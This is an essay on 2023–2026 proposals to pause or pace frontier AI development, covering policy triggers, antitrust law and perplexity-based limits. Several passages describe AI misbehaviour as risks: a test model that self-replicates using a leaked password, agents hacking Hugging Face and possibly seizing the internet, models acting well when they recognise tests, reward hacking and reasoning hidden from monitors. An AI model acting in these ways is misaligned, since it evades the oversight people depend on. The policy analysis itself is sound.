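A cap on training applies whether or not any model has done something alarming. Many people who would reject a cap still accept that developers should *pause* if AI becomes dangerous, that is, halt some part of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. The Indian Express reports that even Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who disagrees with calls for a general slowdown, thinks companies should slow their work if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable. This would leave each company to judge the danger for itself. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks the danger already justifies stopping all of them. He told the same newspaper that he wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development.

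Since 2023, people have made at least five different proposals that a supporter could describe as pausing if AI becomes dangerous.

### The six-month letter and coordinated pausing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to begin immediately, so it didn't depend on a test result. If the labs didn't quickly stop voluntarily, governments were to impose a moratorium.

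"More powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning. The Future of Life Institute suggested total training compute as a proxy in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It was also unclear when the pause should end. The letter asked for at least six months, but it also called on labs to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A signatory who wanted a short delay could have accepted new training runs that autumn, while one who wanted that standard met first might still be waiting. The institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely.

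It offered genetic engineering as a precedent. Scientists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California then prohibited certain experiments and set rules for others. That pause had a fairly clear end. But the scientists probably had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

More than 30,000 people signed the six-month pause letter, including Elon Musk, whose company xAI now trains frontier models. No lab paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law as developments since the letter, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the letter caused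 them.

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed *coordinated pausing*. As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses work on it. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the ability, reduced the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

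Versions of the scheme differ in who decides. Each company could decide for itself under public pressure, or the companies could sign a formal agreement. Each could also sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. All the versions depend on what counts as a "similar" model, and a company whose rival has just failed a test will have a strong reason to argue that its own model is different.

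### How Anthropic's pause clause changed

Some companies have put pause clauses in their safety policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing whenever it became able to build models too powerful for its safeguards. It would test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training compute that accounts for better training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous.

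If a model crossed a warning line before the next set of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write a better one, update the policy and continue. If the model was close to being dangerous, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model was already dangerous, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

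Under the policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe, and it would consult governments first. Otherwise, dangerous models at other companies would not make a dangerous model at Anthropic acceptable. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

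Anthropic loosened the testing rules in October 2024, dropping the fixed tests and the precise safety margin because it didn't think the science was mature enough to support them. Its staff instead had to make a case that each model was far enough from the danger. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

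That promise ended in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It doesn't promise to delay if a close rival is careless, or if it can't tell whether the rival is, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they worry about a race.

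In 2023 Anthropic refused to take rivals' models into account, to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2026 it hoped that tying its delays to rivals would help avoid such a race. The new argument is serious, but it reverses the very part of the old policy that made it demanding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it admit this openly rather than break them quietly later.

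Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it wants, and by July its policy included a line that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, these statements make pausing a "may", whereas the 2023 policy made it a "must".

The trigger has also become more specific. The February policy linked "highly capable" to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July Anthropic decided that a model wouldn't meet this test if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. An outside critic could therefore agree with Anthropic about how much its models speed up research but disagree about whether they had met the test.

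Other companies' promises vary too. Of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, only six had conditions for halting both release and development, including Anthropic's before its rewrite. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, but required safeguards during development only at the higher "Critical" level. Meta promised to stop development if it judged that a model had reached its critical threshold and it couldn't reduce the risk. All these companies judge for themselves how dangerous their models are.

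Companies sometimes pause without waiting for their rivals. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after its security incidents in 2026, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns. These cases suggest that competition doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. But the companies chose when to stop and restart, and neither case is much evidence of whether a company would pause long enough to lose its lead.

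### Bans until safety is established

Tegmark asked AI chief executives to sign the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It also specifies no trigger for its prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes its two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

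The Statement doesn't name a body that would decide when scientists agree or the public approves. Its signatories describe it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The difference would matter if a company produced a convincing safety case and most of the public still objected, because Russell's description leaves out the Statement's requirement for public support.

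It is also unclear when "developing superintelligence" begins. A company training a better coding model could deny that it was developing superintelligence, even if it planned to use the model to design its successors. Krueger's moratorium avoids this problem by covering all frontier development, but in his interview he didn't specify who would impose it or what would end it.

MIRI's draft treaty supplies some of these missing parts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The halt could last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a record, over several years, of researchers solving alignment problems.

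| Proposal | Trigger | Decider | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | None; starts immediately | Companies, then governments | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Unclear; perhaps audited safety protocols |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test | Depends on the version | The failed model and similar ones | Until developers reduce the danger | Meeting defined safety thresholds |
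| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Model crosses a warning line before safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Its own training and releases | Until safeguards are ready | Safeguards in place, or the test was too cautious |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Highly capable model, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Anthropic | Its own development and releases | As needed | Strong safety argument, matching rivals' precautions, or losing the lead |
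| Superintelligence Statement | None | Unset | Developing superintelligence | Indefinite | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Krueger's moratorium | None | Unset | Frontier development everywhere | Indefinite | Unset |
| MIRI's treaty | None | Council led by the US and China | Large training runs and some research | Potentially decades | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |

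Only coordinated pausing and the company policies make a pause conditional on AI becoming dangerous. Supporters of the other proposals think AI is already dangerous enough to warrant a pause, or that waiting to find out would be reckless.

### Who has to prove what

The deepest disagreement is about what developers should do when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. They could continue until someone shows that it is dangerous, or stop until someone shows that it is safe.

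Suppose one side would stop a model only if it is shown to be dangerous, and the other would stop it unless it is shown to be safe. If good evidence shows that 5 of 100 planned models are dangerous and 25 are safe, both sides would stop the 5 and allow the 25, but they would disagree about the 70 still in doubt. Better tests would reduce this disagreement by leaving fewer models in doubt, even if neither side changed its principles. The disagreement will grow if models get better at recognizing tests, because the results will then be less reliable.

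Anthropic's 2023 policy combined the two rules. Training could continue until a warning sign appeared, after which the company had to have safeguards ready or show that the warning was mistaken.

Scher and colleagues make a strong case for halting AI development before AI is proven dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so governments that wait for proof may get it only after someone has trained the model. They would then have to control how people use that model as well as how companies train new ones. Waiting also gives more countries time to acquire chips and build secret data centres. Many experts think there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller risks. An unnecessary halt would delay the benefits of AI, but extinction would be permanent.

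Supporters of continuing AI development can reply that nobody knows how to prove a model safe. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that it was generally not possible to obtain affirmative evidence of safety. A rule that requires proof could therefore ban safe models indefinitely, and people could die waiting for treatments that AI would have found.

They can also point to false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it about nine months later after finding "no strong evidence of misuse" during the staged release. This is a good reason to be careful about predictions of danger, but it is weak evidence about today's models, which can write and run code and help with AI research.

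Some of them also hope that better models will solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be aligned or controllable, and that systems capable enough to solve the problem might already be too dangerous to build. This seems a good reason not to rely on better models for a solution, though it doesn't show that they would fail to find one.

The best argument for continuing is that a halt may not reduce the risk. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, r the share of that risk that a halt would remove, L the harm from a catastrophe and c the cost of the halt. On these terms, a halt is worth its cost if

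p × r × L > c

Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should support a one-year halt if it would remove more than 1% of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would break even only if the halt removed all of the risk. If a halt by careful developers lets a careless one take the lead, the halt could increase the risk, and then no estimate of the harm, however large, would justify it.

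The estimates of r depend heavily on who joins. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued that six months wasn't long enough for other countries to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a halt by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. If they are right, the case for stopping first is much stronger for a joint, verified halt than for one company or country acting alone. People who accept that case could still reasonably want their own company to keep going until others agree to stop.

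### A model that may be able to copy itself

Suppose a US developer is partway through training its largest model. The developer tests whether the model can copy itself to another server, earn money and keep running without help. The model succeeds at 11 of 20 tasks, but for two of them it used a password that a tester had left in a file by mistake. Its score is 55% if those two count and 45% if they don't. Stronger safeguards aren't ready, and two rivals, one American and one Chinese, are about two months behind.

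Anthropic's 2023 policy set the line for this ability at 50%. Under the same policy, the developer would have to pause at 55% but not at 45%, and its own staff would decide whether the two tasks counted. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this line into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster work on safeguards but would not automatically require stronger ones.

| Proposal | What the developer does | What the rivals do |
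|---|---|---|
| Huang's view | Slows down if it believes it is losing control | Continue |
| New six-month halt like the 2023 letter's | Has already stopped, if it agreed to or a government made it | Same |
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary version | Pauses if it accepts that the model failed | Decide for themselves after hearing about the result |
| Coordinated pausing, shared auditor | Pauses if the auditor decides that the model failed | Pause similar models, if they have signed up |
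| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Pauses at 55%, continues at 45% | Continue |
| Anthropic's current policy | May pause, but has no duty to, unless it knows both rivals are careful | Continue |
| Superintelligence Statement | Unclear whether this counts as developing superintelligence | Same |
| Krueger's moratorium or MIRI's treaty | Has already stopped | Have already stopped |

The positions share no requirement to pause, because Anthropic's current policy doesn't require anyone to halt, including the developer. If the developer paused alone for three months, both rivals would probably overtake it, and one might soon have a model with the same ability without having run the test.

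Sharing the result would reduce that danger. Under coordinated pausing, the rivals would at least learn what to look for in their own models, although a careless rival might treat the news as encouragement. Someone who opposes any duty to pause could still support a duty to share such results.

### Why rivals may not be free to agree

In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also recognized that a credible pause needs to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". But Felstead argues that even if the companies settled these questions, their agreement might violate US antitrust law.

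Courts applying the Sherman Act judge most agreements between competitors under a *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as deals to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as illegal *per se*.

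The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If the developer in the last example stops and publishes its test result, and the American rival then independently decides to stop, there is little risk because the two haven't agreed on anything. If they sign a formal pact to stop together, the risk is high. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product, which looks a lot like a joint restraint.

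The features that would make a pause work therefore also create a legal problem. Firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for breaking the deal would all help prove that an agreement exists. The 2023 letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, so a formal agreement to carry it out would probably have faced the same problem.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any deal. But a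 company might still decline to join a pause that a court would eventually uphold, because it would risk years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who needn't follow a federal decision not to sue.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use it to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

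A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. For the same reason, an order under the commerce secretary's proposed power to suspend AI development should be safer than a private deal. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term. A statute would also force legislators to choose what triggers a pause and who decides that the trigger has been met. If they chose capability thresholds, development would continue until a model reached one, which is later than Krueger and MIRI want it to stop.

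## Pacing the frontier in 2026

In 2026 many of the people who build AI came to support *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting them. By December the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it and delayed some of their own work. They had also published different plans for it and kept releasing better models.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories thought AI companies could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate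 a slowdown.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. The government could meet the request by funding research on chip meters and treaty inspections while every company trained models as fast as it could.

That made it easy for people with different plans to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought such measures would work only if they were international and that a bad version could make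 things worse. All three substantively agree on building the tools, but they may not agree on when to use them.

The dispute with the statement's opponents may also be smaller than it sounds. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, but want to avoid a far more extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that the driver can't turn off. On that reading, a company could pace itself without slowing down from its current speed.

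### From warnings to an essay

OpenAI's leaders had made similar statements before Amodei did. The Decoder's *openai says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes a post by Altman and Pachocki calling for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". The same post listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals. In an interview published on 3 September in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said he expected companies would have to slow releases so their controls could catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

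On 12 September Amodei published the essay that made "pacing" a common term. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was his fear, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

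Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the pacing in his title "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

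He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He now argued that an extra year or two of alignment work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This gives pacing a more definite purpose than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and a rough target for how much time to gain.

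Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and also backed independent evaluators, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. Agreeing to pace the frontier doesn't commit anyone to the second or third step. Satya Nadella qualified his support, while Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Donald Trump and the Chinese government dissented. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom. Beijing's dissent is the most serious for Amodei's third step, which can't work without China.

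Huang disagrees less than he appears to, since he thinks each company should slow down when its own systems seem to be getting out of control. Amodei, by contrast, wanted every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face hack had happened to it.

### The two plans of 30 November

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, and a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

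Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Three mostly extended measures Anthropic already supported: risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's June plan had concentrated on releases and on models already in use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that, under the new principles, developers would have to assess the risks when they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training or internal use too.

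Under the fourth principle, a speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, which he considers harmless, but a model might one day build its successor without any human understanding what it had done. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between these two extremes.

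Under the fifth principle, the authorities could block a model's training or deployment if the model reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. The block would presumably last until the developer put those safeguards in place.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarizes two principles that Altman and Brockman proposed for shared industry standards. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Under their proposal, the test for the first threshold would focus on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

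| | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's safety standards | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | A set level of capability without matching safeguards | The next capability threshold, or a limit relative to people |
| **Decider** | Legislators, then an agency that can extend the wait | Public authorities | Unset |
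| **Obligation** | Don't use the model to improve future frontier models | Stop training or deployment if the authorities block it | Don't go further until safeguards are adequate or the limit rises |
| **Enforcement** | Law | Law | Unset |

Altman and Brockman named no agency, number or penalty. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI wants to keep government out, because its June plan called for CAISI to run a compulsory test. But that plan left the final decision on a release to the developer, and the November post does not change that.

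OpenAI's plan is stricter than Amodei's in one respect. Amodei would let a company proceed with any model whose safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman want a limit even on well-behaved systems, because people might lose control of a perfectly aligned AI that was far beyond their understanding. Better safety research could satisfy Amodei's standards, but under OpenAI's plan someone would still have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

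Suppose a developer finishes training a much better model on 1 March 2027, and everyone agrees its safeguards are good. Under Amodei's waiting period, the developer couldn't use the model to improve the next one until 30 April, or 30 May if the law set the wait at 90 days. Under OpenAI's plan, it could start the next morning, provided the model was within the limit relative to people. If the safeguards were poor, both plans would hold the model back, but under Amodei's an official would enforce this.

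Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. China's participation would address only the first reason. If the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause, Amodei disagrees with supporters of a moratorium about more than whether one is practical. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, thinks AI too powerful to control should be illegal whatever the pace of development.

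### How perplexity works as a limit

Any capability threshold needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a common standard in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score a model on text they kept out of its training. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The *loss* on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the average is 0.80. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to that average, or about 2.2, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely options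 for each token. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI reports the average loss, also called log-perplexity, for its *base models*, which have had pretraining but not yet reinforcement learning. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing at about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

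He therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would also agree on a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. Each developer would stay within the limit until it reached the milestone, and the industry would then set the next limit. The main advantage of such a limit over a test for, say, biological weapons is that nobody has to predict which dangerous ability will appear.

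Perplexity also avoids the drift that has weakened compute thresholds, because a model that takes fewer operations to train gets the same score if it predicts text equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity was much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

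The faster models improve, the sooner a perplexity limit would start to matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all scored on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the limit were 0.70, a developer at 0.76 would reach it in under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

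Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki admitted. Companies use different test texts and training data, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing at Anthropic. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss either, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps. The most damaging weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining.

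### Why Anthropic wants other measures

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His figures, as IT之家 reports them, compare loss with an index that combines a model's results on many capability tests. The last two columns apply invented limits to four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Over the line at a loss of 0.89? | Over the line at an index of 145? |
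|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |

The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable, whereas the index limit would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index, and three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

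Kaplan also expected a loss limit to change what companies do. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals. They could also game the measure, because a developer under such a limit benefits from a bad score, which is usually much easier to produce than a good one. The developer might exclude the kind of text the test uses from pretraining, then restore the missing ability later.

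Some evidence suggests that a loss limit would hold back the better-behaved models. In Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The scores improve as the pretrained models get larger. But Kaplan warned that models have also become more aware of being tested, so the larger ones may score better partly because they behave well when they recognize a test.

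He prefers a mixture of capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These would start to matter at different times. A company can check loss during pretraining and stop partway through, but it can't fully test the finished model's abilities until reinforcement learning is over, by which time the model exists and someone could steal it.

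A limit based on research speed would apply to the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Research speed is the measure closest to the danger in the July statement, but it is probably the hardest to turn into a number that rivals would accept. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, it found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

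The dispute over measures is partly about which danger a limit should address. Pachocki worries about models that people can't monitor, and Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Loss is a sensible warning sign for that danger, but o3 shows that it can fail to reflect much of what a model can do. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies could still agree on a combination. They would have to decide what happens when the measures disagree, as the measures would have for GPT-4.5 and o3.

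### What the companies did

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued and will offset some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

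Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in a filing on 26 October, before it listed its shares. Its author believes that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. METR's team inside the company could probably check some of this, so Amodei had at least one good reason to make embedded evaluators his first step.

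The company is also trying a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead, and Anthropic decides which category research belongs to. Amodei described the wait as a small first step and an experiment.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI companies should stop unilaterally, found the offer almost absurdly small. He assumed that Anthropic could no longer stop AI after six more generations of Claude. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. By the same arithmetic, legal waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference. Both figures are probably too high, because companies could keep using older models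 for the same research during each wait.

In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to make them safer and more secure. NDTV Profit quotes the company as saying this came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That is a fair argument for shared rules, and it also applies to Anthropic's delay.

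Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both also had stronger models that they had not released. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of which was markedly better than Fable 5.2. Anthropic was therefore postponing its next pretraining run when it already had a model much stronger than any it sold.

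These releases don't strictly contradict Amodei, who never promised to stop them. If the main danger is AI building better AI, a company's use of its own unreleased models matters more than what it sells. Anthropic has also given up some sales for safety. It held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and later paused the general release of some newer models. Still, each new release gives rivals a reason to hurry, and the July signatories wanted help with that pressure.

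### How much action the endorsements share

The September endorsements share very little substance. Agreeing to "pace the frontier" didn't oblige Musk, Altman or Hassabis to delay a training run, accept a limit or support a law. Altman went further by promising evaluators, and OpenAI later delivered a reduced version of what he had promised.

Amodei's and Altman's November plans have more in common. Both would require a developer to hold back a model that crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Osman and Holt shared a similar rule. Altman's plan is closer to Osman's, since no outside body would make the decision, and Amodei's is closer to Holt's. The plans would lead to different outcomes for the disputed model, which the company considers safe and an agency doesn't. Amodei and Altman could also disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold, because neither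 has set a number and their companies favour different measures.

Publishing their loss figures is a smaller step, but it is the clearest action OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November, and Anthropic followed 12 days later. Both had treated the figures as commercially sensitive, so publishing them meant giving something up, and anyone can verify that they did it.

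This is also the best evidence for the reply that direction comes before detail. Altman called his limits "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". He could argue that nobody can choose a sensible number before companies share their data, and that they won't share it until they agree on what it is for. Pachocki cited Amodei's September essay when he explained why he was publishing OpenAI's figures. Within two weeks, Kaplan had replied and exposed a serious flaw in the proposed measure. Demanding a finished rule in September might have produced a worse rule or none.

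The reply gets weaker the longer the details stay open. At the rate METR calculated, models could pass a sensible first limit while companies were still negotiating it. Agreement may also get harder once everyone can see whom a number would affect. A company whose gains come mostly from reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on loss, while one that is better at pretraining would prefer an index.

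Anthropic's delayed training run is due to start in January, and Amodei has promised to postpone it further if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. Under the law he proposes, a public authority could block the run if the safeguards fell short. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its safeguards are adequate.

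## Whether a vague shared term can grow into a rule

One defence of Altman's November plan is that people should agree on a direction first and fill in the details later. "Pacing" is a poor test of that defence because it has been in wide use only since September 2026. "Meaningful human control" over weapons has a much longer record. Campaigners proposed it in 2013, and diplomats have spent most of the time since trying to turn it, or a substitute, into rules.

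### Why agree before settling the details

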